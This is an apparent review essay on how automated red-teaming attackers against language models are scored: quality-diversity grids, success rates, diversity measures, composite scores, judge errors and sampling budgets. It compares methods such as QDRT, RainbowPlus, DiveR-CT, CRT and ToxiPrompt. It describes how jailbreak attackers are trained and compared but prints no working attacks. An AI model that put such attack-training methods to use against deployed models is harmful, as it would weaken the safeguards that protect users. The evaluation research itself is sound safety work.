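QD-score = sum of the judge's scores over all filled cells  
coverage = (number of filled cells) / (number of cells)

Take an invented grid with two risks and three styles, and two archives that fill it differently.

| Cell | Narrow archive | Wide archive |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role play | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Fraud, slang | 0.90 | 0.45 |
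| Fraud, hypothetical | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Privacy, role play | empty | 0.45 |
| Privacy, slang | empty | 0.45 |
| Privacy, hypothetical | empty | 0.45 |
| **QD-score** | **2.70** | **2.70** |
| **Coverage** | **50%** | **100%** |

The two archives have equal QD-scores, and the wide archive has higher coverage. But if an attack must score at least 0.5 to count as a success, the narrow archive holds three successful attacks and the wide one holds none.

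The QD-score equals the number of cells times coverage times the average score of a filled cell, so a reader who has both QD-score and coverage can tell whether a method leads because it fills more cells or because its attacks are stronger. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* reports both for its method, QDRT, on a grid of 14 risks and 11 styles, where the highest possible QD-score is 154. QDRT trains four small attackers and assigns each a share of the styles. Each attacker is given a target cell, and its reward is the judge's score multiplied by the probability that the reply has the requested risk and the probability that the prompt has the requested style.

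The table shows results against Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | QD-score | Coverage | Average score of a filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 | 40% | 0.52 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 58% | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 | 74% | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 102.2 | 96% | 0.69 |

QDRT's QD-score is 27% higher than the GFlowNet's, entirely because it fills more cells. Its average score is slightly lower, though this may be because the extra cells are harder to attack. (Rainbow Teaming started from weaker example prompts than the trained attackers did, so its row is not a fair test of the method.)

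QDRT also has the advantage of training on the categories that define the score, which the GFlowNet's training does not use. Naming the target cell helps a great deal even without reinforcement learning. An attacker that learned to aim for named cells only by imitating examples covered 75% of the grid.

GPT-4.1 had labelled the styles, so the researchers had a different model relabel them to check whether the result depended on the labeller. QDRT still led the GFlowNet by 96.2 to 71.7. This is good evidence that the lead isn't a quirk of one judge, but the second model chose from the same 11 styles. The researchers acknowledge that a different list of styles could change the scores and leave that test to future work.

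Coverage can also mislead. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, reports that a search filled 36 of 216 cells (16.7%) across four targets. One target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never complied with an attack, but its archive still contained prompts because a cell keeps its best attempt even when that attempt fails. Low coverage is just as hard to interpret, because the target may be robust, the search may have been too short, or some combinations of strategy, encoding and length may be impossible to produce.

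Other researchers therefore treat the grid as only a partial measure of diversity. *T-MAP* (2026) measures the diversity of the archived text separately because coverage does not measure it definitively. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies the same kind of search to models that grade reasoning, warns that a 5 × 5 grid does not cover the space of possible texts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and the QD-score and instead groups prompts by the compatibility of their text.

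### Three success rates from one archive

Keeping a single prompt per cell discards many attacks that work. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, instead keep every prompt that the judge scores above 0.6. They then had to decide which prompts to count when comparing their archive with Rainbow Teaming's, and they reported three versions. These are the results for Ministral 8B with one set of starting prompts:

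| Prompts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, one per cell | 54.36% |
| RainbowPlus, all prompts | 87.39% |
| RainbowPlus, median prompt in each cell | 91.65% |
| RainbowPlus, best prompt in each cell | 95.55% |

The choice changes RainbowPlus's success rate by eight percentage points without any change to the search. The paper's abstract reports the 95.55% rate alongside a count of 10,418 unique prompts, but the rate covers only the best prompt in each cell, while the count is the average size of the full archive. Dang and colleagues also measured diversity only for the best prompts, because computing self-BLEU for the full archive would have taken too long, so they don't report how much the 10,418 prompts differ from one another.

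The gap over Rainbow Teaming may be partly due to a weak baseline. Samvelyan and colleagues reported success rates of at least 90% on all their main targets, but Dang and colleagues' version stayed below 6% on Gemma 2 9B with five of six sets of starting prompts. Dang and colleagues ran half as many rounds and rewrote prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. The targets and judges also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap the shorter run and smaller model explain.

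### RedRFT's complaints and its score

A grid needs a list of categories. RedRFT, the shared code base from Zheng and colleagues, combines success and diversity without one. It grew out of three complaints about how researchers had evaluated attackers trained by reinforcement learning:

- They reported novelty rewards recorded during training, although the collection of earlier prompts kept growing. A prompt written early had fewer others to resemble.
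- They did not remove gibberish before measuring success and diversity.
- They had no single score for overall performance.

Hong and colleagues are an exception to the complaint about recorded rewards, because they measured diversity on equal-sized samples. The complaint about gibberish is well founded. For example, OpenAI's version of CRT produced unreadable attacks.

RedRFT waits until training ends, then scores every prompt's diversity against the complete collection:

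D(x) = −log ρ(x)

Here ρ(x) is the density of prompts around x, estimated from the distance κ to its k-th nearest neighbour. A prompt in a crowded region has a high density and so a low diversity. The cumulative toxicity-diversity score is

S(τ) = Σ R(y) · D(x) · 1[R(y) > τ and G(x) < g]

where G(x) is the gibberish score and g is its limit. A prompt contributes only if it is readable and successful, and it contributes more if it is unusual.

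The plotted scores cannot come from the formulas exactly as printed. The formulas simplify D(x) to log κ, which is negative for any distance below 1. For embeddings of length 1, this happens whenever a prompt's cosine similarity to its k-th neighbour exceeds 0.5, so a successful prompt in a crowded region would lower the total. The formula also sums contributions from up to 50,000 prompts, yet every method's reported score is below 0.5. The researchers probably rescaled the diversity score and took an average. They interpret the low scores as evidence of significant room for improvement, but a reader who doesn't know the scale cannot tell how far 0.5 is from the best achievable score.

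### Five methods on one code base

Attackers often differ in small details of their training code, which can affect results as much as the methods do. In RedRFT's tests, for example, collecting 256 prompts before each update generally worked better than collecting 64. Zheng and colleagues therefore rebuilt five methods on the same code: ordinary reinforcement learning, the 2023 method that rewards varied replies, CRT, DiveR-CT, and their own earlier method, CALM, which rewards novelty at each token instead of once per prompt. Each attacker was a GPT-2 model given 50,000 queries, and the targets were also GPT-2 models.

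In the plotted results, DiveR-CT beat both CRT and ordinary reinforcement learning, while CALM was comparable to the methods that reward whole prompts. CALM found effective prompts faster than DiveR-CT, but they were less varied. The researchers also tried a sixth attacker that used D(x) as its novelty reward. It led by a large margin when the target continued film reviews, which is unsurprising because the evaluation also used D(x). When the target followed instructions, it did only about as well as the others.

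Zheng and colleagues conclude from DiveR-CT's lead that constrained optimisation works better. However, the appendix shows that their version of DiveR-CT solves a different problem from the original, which maximised novelty while constraining success.

| Aim | Original DiveR-CT | DiveR-CT in RedRFT | CRT in RedRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Constraint | Maximised | Maximised |
| Novelty of meaning | Maximised, against nearest prompts | Maximised, against nearest prompts | Maximised, against a sample of earlier prompts |
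| Fluency | Constraint | Constraint | Fixed penalty for gibberish |

The appendix states this choice and adds that changing one line of the configuration would constrain success too. But the published comparison does not test success as a constraint, and it does not isolate the effect of the fluency constraint because the two methods also measure novelty differently. The novelty reward more likely explains DiveR-CT's lead in RedRFT, since it mattered far more than the fluency constraint in Zhao and colleagues' own experiments.

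### ToxiPrompt's harmonic mean

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, train an attacker in two stages. The first rewards only diversity, and the second mainly rewards harmful replies, with a small weight on novelty. They choose which version of the attacker to keep by the harmonic mean of toxicity T and diversity D:

HM = 2TD / (T + D)

T is the toxicity of the most toxic of several replies to each prompt, averaged over all prompts. When choosing an attacker, Lee and Lee calculate D by combining self-BLEU with the share of two-word sequences that are unique, but when reporting results, they define D as one minus self-BLEU.

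They trained and tested the methods on Llama 3.2 1B. GBRT, one of the rivals, uses the target's gradients to improve its prompts.

| Method | Diversity (1 − self-BLEU) | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 0.534 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| GBRT | 0.597 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
| GFlowNet | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| CALM | 0.768 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.970 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

ToxiPrompt leads on both attack success and prompt diversity, so it would rank first under any score that rises with each of them. Using the harmonic mean affects only the size of its lead over CALM, which is 15%. A plain average would give 18% and a product 35%.

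Lee and Lee also claim an improvement of up to 55% over the best baseline on other targets. That figure compares ToxiPrompt with CALM on Mistral 7B, where the GFlowNet was a stronger baseline. The GFlowNet's harmonic mean was 0.555, and ToxiPrompt's was 26% higher at 0.699. Nearly all of that difference comes from diversity, because their toxicity scores were almost the same, at 0.543 and 0.546.

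That diversity is doubtful because ToxiPrompt's score has no term for fluency. The five most successful prompts printed in the paper mostly end in unrelated words from several languages, many of them obscene. Such strings count as highly diverse under Self-BLEU, but RedRFT's gibberish filter might have removed many of them. The toxicity scores also have problems. One printed reply scores 0.76 although it only recommends treating an issue sensitively.

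A small human study gives ToxiPrompt better support. Three people rated 20 replies per method, drawn from each method's 30 most harmful. ToxiPrompt's replies averaged 0.85 for harmfulness, compared with 0.52 for CALM's. This suggests that ToxiPrompt's strongest attacks work, but the ratings don't show how well its typical prompt works or how varied its prompts are.

### What the composite scores conceal

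Three attackers with invented scores show how the common formulas differ.

| Success, diversity | Average | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.0, 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The average conceals imbalance, as a summed reward does, and rates (0.9, 0.1) as highly as (0.5, 0.5).

The product penalises imbalance, but it conceals whether an attacker is lopsided or simply poor. An attacker at (0.3, 0.3) also scores 0.09.

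The harmonic mean is the product divided by the average. It can never be more than twice the lower score, so a high score on one aim adds little when the other score is low. For an attacker with success 0.9 and diversity 0.1, raising success to 1.0 would lift the harmonic mean only from 0.180 to 0.182. The harmonic mean also ranks (0.5, 0.5) above (1.0, 0.3), while the product does the reverse, and a tester could reasonably prefer either attacker.

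None of the three formulas shows whether success or diversity is low. An attacker with a success of 0.1 and a diversity of 0.9, whose prompts are varied but mostly harmless, gets the same score from each formula as one with a success of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1.

The scale of the diversity measure can also change how attackers rank. By harmonic mean, an attacker with success 0.5 and diversity 0.5 scores 0.50, ahead of one with success 0.8 and diversity 0.3, which scores 0.44. If a researcher chooses a measure with a wider range that doubles both diversity scores, the second attacker leads by 0.69 to 0.67. Rankings by the average can reverse in the same way, but rankings by the product cannot, because doubling every diversity score doubles every product.

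A more serious problem arises when researchers average success and diversity over a whole set before combining them. Suppose an attacker spends half its attempts repeating one prompt that always works and the other half writing new, harmless prompts that share no words. Its success rate is 0.5, and so is one minus its self-BLEU. The harmonic mean is therefore 0.5, although the attacker has found only one working attack. Multiplying the scores for each prompt first, as RedRFT does, would give this attacker a score near zero if the diversity scale starts at zero, because its successful prompts are all alike and its varied prompts all fail. The problem would also show in the QD-score, since only one cell would hold a successful attack.

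## Do success and diversity always conflict? Training experiments from 2026

A combined score matters most when attack success and prompt diversity conflict, so that one falls as the other rises. Results from 2026 seem mixed. In one study, the more successful attackers also had more varied successful attacks, but in two others diversity fell as success rose.

### More successful attackers with more varied successes

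In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from April 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an attacker, Qwen3-8B, to pursue any goal that a tester describes in ordinary language. They trained it on 15 goals, such as producing insults, and held back six, such as producing malware. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and questions for the judge. Each instruction to the attacker named one example and one disguise. The reward was -0.2 for badly formatted output, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one.

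Training raised the best attacker's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals and from 20.9% to 29.4% on the new goals. Another attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals.

Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity by the average cosine similarity between successful attacks on the same goal. Among the best attackers for each of three training targets, the more successful ones also had more diverse successes. But the untrained model's successes were slightly more diverse than those of the trained attackers on average, so training for success seems to have reduced diversity somewhat. The evidence is thin, since each result comes from a single run and the charts don't give exact values. Even if success and diversity were unrelated, three attackers would rank in the same order on both about one time in six.

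Measuring diversity only among successful attacks could also produce this pattern. Suppose two attackers each use ten disguises equally often, and that attacks are 0.2 apart if they share a disguise and 0.6 apart if they don't. If two of the first attacker's disguises work, half the pairs of successful attacks share one, and the mean distance is 0.40. If eight of the second attacker's disguises work, an eighth of the pairs share one, and the mean distance is 0.55. The second attacker has more success and more diverse successes, although both write equally varied attacks. This explanation is plausible because the NVIDIA attackers often followed the examples and disguises in their instructions, but the researchers did not test it.

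They also tried adding a diversity term with the same weight as the success reward. With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, and one pass through the training data, the term slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the new goals, and the successful attacks became more diverse than even the untrained model's. With Gemma 3 12B as both target and judge, and three passes, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals. This had been the best configuration without the term. The two configurations differed in target, judge and length of training, so the cause of the collapse is unclear.

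The size of the success reward might matter here. The main text gives it as 1, but the appendix on diversity gives it as 0.2, even for the configuration the main text describes as the best. If a success earned only 0.2, an attacker could gain as much by lowering an attack's average similarity from 0.5 to 0.3 as by making it work. With a reward of 1, that change would be worth a fifth of a success.

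The diversity term also has a design weakness, because it compares each attack only with a fixed set that the untrained model wrote, not with what the attacker has written since. An attacker could therefore find one kind of attack unlike that set and keep repeating it.

### Success rises while diversity falls

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, alternately trained an attacker and a target, and found that the attacker settled on a narrow set of fictional framings. In a test against a fixed target, GPT-4.1, adding an entropy bonus raised the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they read the attacks, they found that most of the added variety was in surface wording.

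Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce this loss of diversity with different models and a criterion fixed before training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini. The attacker earned 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, with no reward for variety. Its instructions gave it a harmful request but no strategy for disguising it. Each round updated the attacker twice and the target once, training the target to refuse some of the successful attacks. Tava ran the experiment three times, for 12 rounds each.

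After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, called behaviours, that were not in its training set. Tava then calculated attack diversity retention (ADR):

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

d_b(u) is the mean cosine distance between the attacks on behaviour b after u updates, and d_b(0) is the same quantity for the untrained attacker. Both sums run over the behaviours for which the attacker wrote at least two valid attacks both before training and after u updates. A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Unlike the NVIDIA measure, this one includes failed attacks.

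A run met the criterion for reduced diversity only if the retention and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75. The attacker's success rate on its first attempt at each behaviour also had to rise by at least ten percentage points, because an attacker that has stopped working can be repetitive too. Further conditions limited invalid attacks and the target's refusals of harmless requests.

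| Round | Retention in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Success on first attempt in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Run 1 narrowly missed it at round 8, when its interval reached 0.754. Requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

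Diversity rose at first in both runs, to 1.41 after one update in run 1 and to 1.66 after two in run 2. At round 4, run 1 had ten times its original success rate and about as much diversity as before training.

Part of the later decline occurred because attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. By the end, attacks in runs 1 and 3 were about twice their original length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals around these values were below 1 but extended above 0.75, so diversity still fell, but not by enough to meet the criterion. The final intervals may also overstate the certainty of the results, because Tava decided to stop training after seeing the latest results fall below the threshold.

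### A frozen target and a changing one

Updating the target might itself cause the narrowing, since each update could leave fewer attacks that work. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested this by training one attacker against a target that kept learning (co-training), another against a frozen target, and a third with a changing target and half the usual learning rate. Each attacker had 24 updates, called iterations. Success here is the share of all test attacks that worked against the original target.

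| Attacker | Success, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 | Retention, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 50.0% | 0.891 | 83.7% | 0.552 |
| Frozen target | 61.1% | 0.496 | 67.3% | 0.519 |
| Co-trained target, half learning rate | 16.3% | 0.995 | 53.4% | 0.705 |

At iteration 12, the attacker with the frozen target had lost half its diversity, while the one with the co-trained target had lost only about a tenth. By iteration 24, their diversity levels had almost converged. Co-training the target seems to have delayed the loss of diversity but not prevented it.

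The halfway gap may overstate the delay, because there was only one run per setting. The co-trained and frozen runs were identical in set-up until after iteration 2, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The three runs in Tava's first study, which also used a changing target, had retentions of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so the co-trained run's 0.891 is unusually high. Averaging all four co-trained runs gives 0.763, which would reduce the gap from 0.40 to about 0.27.

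The attackers also differed in success, which complicates the comparison. At success rates between 50% and 60%, average retention was 0.87 with the co-trained target, 0.64 with the frozen one and 0.71 at half the learning rate. These averages cover only one to four checkpoints per attacker, but they suggest that the attacker trained against the frozen target was less diverse even at similar success. At success rates of 70% or more, the averages for the co-trained and frozen targets were close, at 0.55 and 0.51.

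The narrowing more likely came from the success-only reward than from the changing target. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more similar to each other than the attacker's valid attacks were overall, so rewarding them pulled the attacker towards a narrower set. Attacks most similar to an earlier success also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest, whether or not the target had just been updated. But Tava did not change the reward, so the experiment does not establish that the reward caused the narrowing.

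A small advantage in success rate was enough for one opening to dominate. Near the end of training, the attacker with the co-trained target began 83% to 88% of its attacks with the same four words. These attacks succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If the attacker had used that opening only half the time, and the success rates had stayed the same, its overall success rate would have been 57% instead of about 60%. It might therefore have kept much more diversity with little loss of success.

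### How both findings can hold

One interpretation of the results is that training can improve both success and diversity while an attacker is well inside the Pareto frontier, but not once the attacker reaches it.

Tava's co-trained attacker fits this account early in training. By iteration 8, it had improved on both measures. At least one of its eight attempts worked for 92% of the behaviours, up from 23% before training, and its retention was 1.105. From iteration 12 to 24, its success rose by 34 percentage points while its retention fell from 0.891 to 0.552. But the fall alone does not show that the attacker had reached the frontier, because a success-only reward does not favour diversity even when the attacker could keep it without losing any success.

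Exploration can explain gains in both aims, as Hong and colleagues suggested when CRT's novelty rewards also raised success on instruction-following targets.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, found both patterns when they varied the diversity rewards of a multi-turn attacker. They tested each version on 30 harmful goals, with five attempts per goal. Removing the reward for varied strategies lowered success from 66.7% to 57.3% and diversity from 0.259 to 0.235, so the reward seems to have helped both.

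Too much weight on diversity did reduce success. With the diversity rewards at a scale of 0.25, the attacker achieved all 30 goals at least once in five attempts. It achieved 28 at a scale of 0.7, the main setting, and 22 at 1.5. The difference between 30 and 28 could easily be chance, but the fall to 22 is less likely to be.

CoFiBreak gives diversity rewards only to attacks that pass an effectiveness threshold. When Song and colleagues set that threshold to zero, diversity rose to 0.321 but success fell to 41.3%. Research on reasoning models found a similar effect. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding variety only among correct answers worked well, but rewarding it among all answers severely reduced test performance because the model wrote longer and longer answers to get the reward. *Recycling Failures* (2026) also reports a training method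 that produced answers to mathematics problems that were both more varied and more often correct than those from a standard method.

Comparing different attackers can also give a different answer from following one attacker through training. In Tava's second study, the attacker with the co-trained target became less diverse as it became more successful. But at iteration 24 it was both more successful and more diverse than the attacker with the frozen target, although the difference in diversity was small enough to be due to chance. Someone who saw only those two finished attackers might conclude that success and diversity rise together.

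The NVIDIA trend comes from a comparison of this kind. Some training runs may have gone better than others and produced attackers that did better on both success and diversity. Such a comparison cannot show whether any one attacker could become more successful without losing diversity. To find out, the researchers would need to train attackers against the same target with several diversity weights, and repeat each run.

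Tava's design follows the same attacker over time but has no diversity reward, so it cannot show how much success a tester would have to give up to keep the original variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment with an entropy bonus comes closer to measuring this tradeoff. The bonus lowered success by about ten percentage points and raised embedding distance by 0.04. That result applies to one way of encouraging variety, and a reward for new strategies might reduce success less.

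## How the choice of operating point changes which method looks best

A table with one success rate and one diversity score per method does not show which method is best unless one method leads on both. Otherwise, the reader has to decide how much success to give up for more diversity, or how low a success rate to accept. In the published results, small changes to these decisions are enough to change which method is best.

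### Re-ranking OpenAI's attackers

Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak results suit this exercise because their six methods balance attack success and diversity very differently. The last two columns below are weighted sums of success rate and overall diversity, calculated from the published averages, with each column's weights adding up to 1.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Score with 0.5 on success | Score with 0.6 on success |
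|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Vanilla reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.490 | **0.584** |
| Curiosity (CRT) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.385 | 0.446 |
| Single-step training | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.578 |
| Multi-step training | 0.86 | 0.15 | **0.505** | 0.576 |
| Multi-step training, style measure | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.465 | 0.530 |

Multi-step training ranks first when attack success and diversity are weighted equally. Vanilla training overtakes it when the weight on success rises above about 0.565, even though vanilla training's attacks are nearly all alike. At a success weight of 0.6, multi-step training drops to third. The untrained attacker ranks first only when the weight on success is below about 0.10.

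No weighted sum of success and diversity ranks single-step training first, although no other method beats it on both. The invented attacker C had the same problem. But the frontier bends inward only slightly at single-step training. At its success rate of 0.89, a straight line between vanilla and multi-step training gives a diversity of 0.111, while single-step training has 0.11. Rounding could account for the difference.

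A tester might instead set a minimum success rate and take the most diverse attacker that meets it. Only vanilla training meets a minimum of 0.9. The tester would choose single-step training at 0.88 and multi-step training at 0.8. With no minimum, the most diverse attacker is the untrained one, which fails 99% of the time.

Equal weights also favor success, because success ranges from 0.01 to 0.96 in this table and diversity only from 0.02 to 0.24, so success determines most of the score. If the tester divides every diversity score by 0.24, so that the most diverse method scores 1 on diversity, multi-step training leads at equal weights, with 0.74 against 0.69 for its style version. Vanilla training then scores highest only when success has a weight above 0.84.

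Changing the diversity measure can also change which method looks best. Multi-step training dominates its style version when diversity is measured overall. On style diversity, which ignores the subject of an attack, the style version scores 0.48 and multi-step training scores 0.38. The style version is then on the frontier and ranks first when success and style diversity are weighted equally, with 0.635 against 0.620 for multi-step and 0.600 for single-step training. When success has a weight of 0.6, multi-step training leads again, by 0.668 to 0.666.

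These narrow leads are unreliable. When attack success and overall diversity are weighted equally, the top three methods' scores differ by only 0.015, while the variation in multi-step training's success rate between runs (±0.09) shifts its score by 0.045. Testing the same attackers on more goals would not remove this variation, because it comes from differences between trained attackers, so OpenAI would have to train more of them. The large differences are more reliable, but three runs per method are too few to rank OpenAI's own three methods.

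### Which prompts the diversity score covers

The untrained attacker is easily the most diverse method in OpenAI's table. Zhao and colleagues' main table for DiveR-CT has a similar entry, zero-shot prompting, which succeeds 0.1% of the time. Of the eight methods in that table, zero-shot prompting has the lowest mean embedding distance, ties for the lowest Vendi score on embeddings, and has the second-lowest diversity by self-BLEU. It ranks higher only on the Vendi score for wording, where it is fifth.

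The most likely reason is that the two studies count different prompts. Zhao and colleagues measure diversity only among prompts whose replies scored above 0.5. Beutel and colleagues measure it across all the attacks at a given step, so failed attacks count as much as successful ones. They state this rule for the prompt-injection test, and the jailbreak figures appear to follow it. But the studies also use different attackers, targets and embedding models, and OpenAI's untrained attacker receives a new goal and example each time, which would make its attacks more diverse under either rule. Comparing the two studies therefore does not isolate the effect of the counting rule.

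In a hypothetical example, two attackers each write 1,000 prompts, of which 100 succeed. The first attacker's successes are rewordings of one prompt and are 0.1 apart, while all its other pairs of prompts are 0.8 apart. The second attacker's prompts are all 0.4 apart.

| Prompts counted | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| The 100 successes | 0.10 | 0.40 |

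The first attacker looks twice as diverse under one rule and a quarter as diverse under the other. The second row is the useful one for a tester who collects faults.

However, measuring diversity only among successful prompts can make an attacker that rarely succeeds look better than it is. When Hong and colleagues attacked GPT2-alpaca, ordinary reinforcement learning had a high embedding distance among its successful prompts, but few of its prompts passed the higher toxicity thresholds. The researchers note that such an attacker is not generally considered effective. Diversity scores for successful prompts should therefore be reported with the number of successes.

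Studies also differ in when they collect the prompts. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues score everything the attacker wrote during training, while Beutel and colleagues score the finished attacker. Suppose one attacker works through ten themes in turn during training, another writes about the same three themes throughout, and prompts are 0.1 apart within a theme and 0.7 apart between themes. Over the whole run, the mean distance between prompts is 0.64 for the first attacker and 0.50 for the second. By the end, the first writes only about its last theme, so its mean distance is 0.10, while the second's is still 0.50. The second attacker is therefore the better one to reuse on the next model, even though the first produced a more varied collection of prompts.

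### Thresholds, attempts and judges

Changing the judge's threshold can reverse the ranking of two attackers whose scores are distributed differently. If the replies to one attacker all score 0.6, its success rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.7. If half of the replies to another attacker score 0.95 and the rest score 0.1, its success rate is 50% at both thresholds.

DiveR-CT's results could be sensitive to the choice of threshold because it was designed to stop pursuing higher scores once replies were harmful enough. A stricter threshold might reduce its successes more than CRT's, but Zhao and colleagues report results only at 0.5. CRT's lead over earlier methods on the instruction-following tasks is more robust because it held at every threshold Hong and colleagues plotted.

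The number of attempts can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two ways to make Llama 2 13B Chat comply with harmful requests. Varying the settings used to sample the target's replies had a success rate of 0.89, while searching for a string of text to add to the request had a rate of 0.31. But the first method drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the second drew one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

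They then tested how often repeated sampling alone would succeed. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature, and found at least one reply judged successful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%.

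Allowing more attempts also favors methods that give many requests some chance of success over methods that succeed reliably on a few. In another of their experiments, the chance of success on a single try stayed near 0.2 at most sampling settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of working. For example, if every request works 20% of the time, ten tries give at least one success for 89% of requests. If one request in five always works and the others never do, the success rate is 20% with either one try or ten.

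In OpenAI's jailbreak test, vanilla training's only advantage is its higher attack success rate. That advantage disappears when one success in ten attempts is enough, because multi-step training then also reaches 100%. On these figures, a tester who can make ten attempts per goal has no reason to choose vanilla training, since multi-step training matches its success rate and produces more diverse prompts.

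The judge's errors can produce a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two targets each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's replies correctly, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies for the first target, but recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

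The same formula applies to two attackers tested on one target. Attacks that contain garbled text, for instance, may draw rambling replies that the judge misreads as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. If both error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

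They hold that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says they conclude that published comparisons rarely meet these two conditions, and objects that they do not quantify how much evidence is lost as a result.

Their examples mostly use fixed lists of harmful requests. Attackers such as CRT and DiveR-CT choose their own subjects, so their success rates also depend on how easy it is to provoke the kinds of harm they choose. This makes comparing studies even harder, because two such attackers with equal success rates may have solved problems of very different difficulty.

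### Rivals at their default settings

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Beutel and colleagues ran CRT with the coefficients suggested in its paper, although Hong and colleagues warn that these may need retuning. OpenAI's version also compared new attacks only with those from the last ten batches rather than the whole history, so an attacker could return to an old theme after ten batches without a penalty. CRT's success rate of 0.69 and diversity of 0.08 therefore come from one untuned setting of a modified method. A better setting might have moved its results closer to those of OpenAI's attackers.

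In Zhao and colleagues' results, the comparison between DiveR-CT and CRT depends heavily on the settings chosen for each. At a threshold of 0.9, DiveR-CT matches the success rate of CRT at its default weight of 1.0 and beats it on all four diversity measures. If they had published only DiveR-CT at a threshold of 0.5 and the same CRT setting, CRT would have led by 38 points on success and trailed on every diversity measure. This would have looked like a simple trade-off between two reasonable methods, even though it came entirely from the settings.

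Another pairing makes CRT look more diverse on the wording measures. With its weight lowered to 0.3, CRT has a self-BLEU diversity of 0.829, compared with 0.746 for DiveR-CT at a threshold of 0.9, but CRT's success rate is only about half of DiveR-CT's. Zhao and colleagues' main table avoids both problems by matching success rates, but their tests on the Llama chat models do not.

### A precedent from text generation

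Researchers met the same problem several years earlier when comparing two ways of training text generators. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word of human text. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator to fool a second network, which tries to tell generated text from real text. From 2017, a series of papers reported that GANs wrote better sentences, but most of those papers measured only quality.

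*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the ordinary model had been at a disadvantage because of its sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature usually improves each sentence but makes the set more repetitive. The paper used a standard test in which a fixed network, the oracle, defines good text. Each model's score measures how improbable its sentences are under the oracle, so lower is better.

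| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Lowering the temperature moves the ordinary model from last place to first on quality, without retraining. But its best score is of little use, because at a temperature near zero it writes the same sequence over and over. Neither ranking is enough to show which method is better, because both measure only quality.

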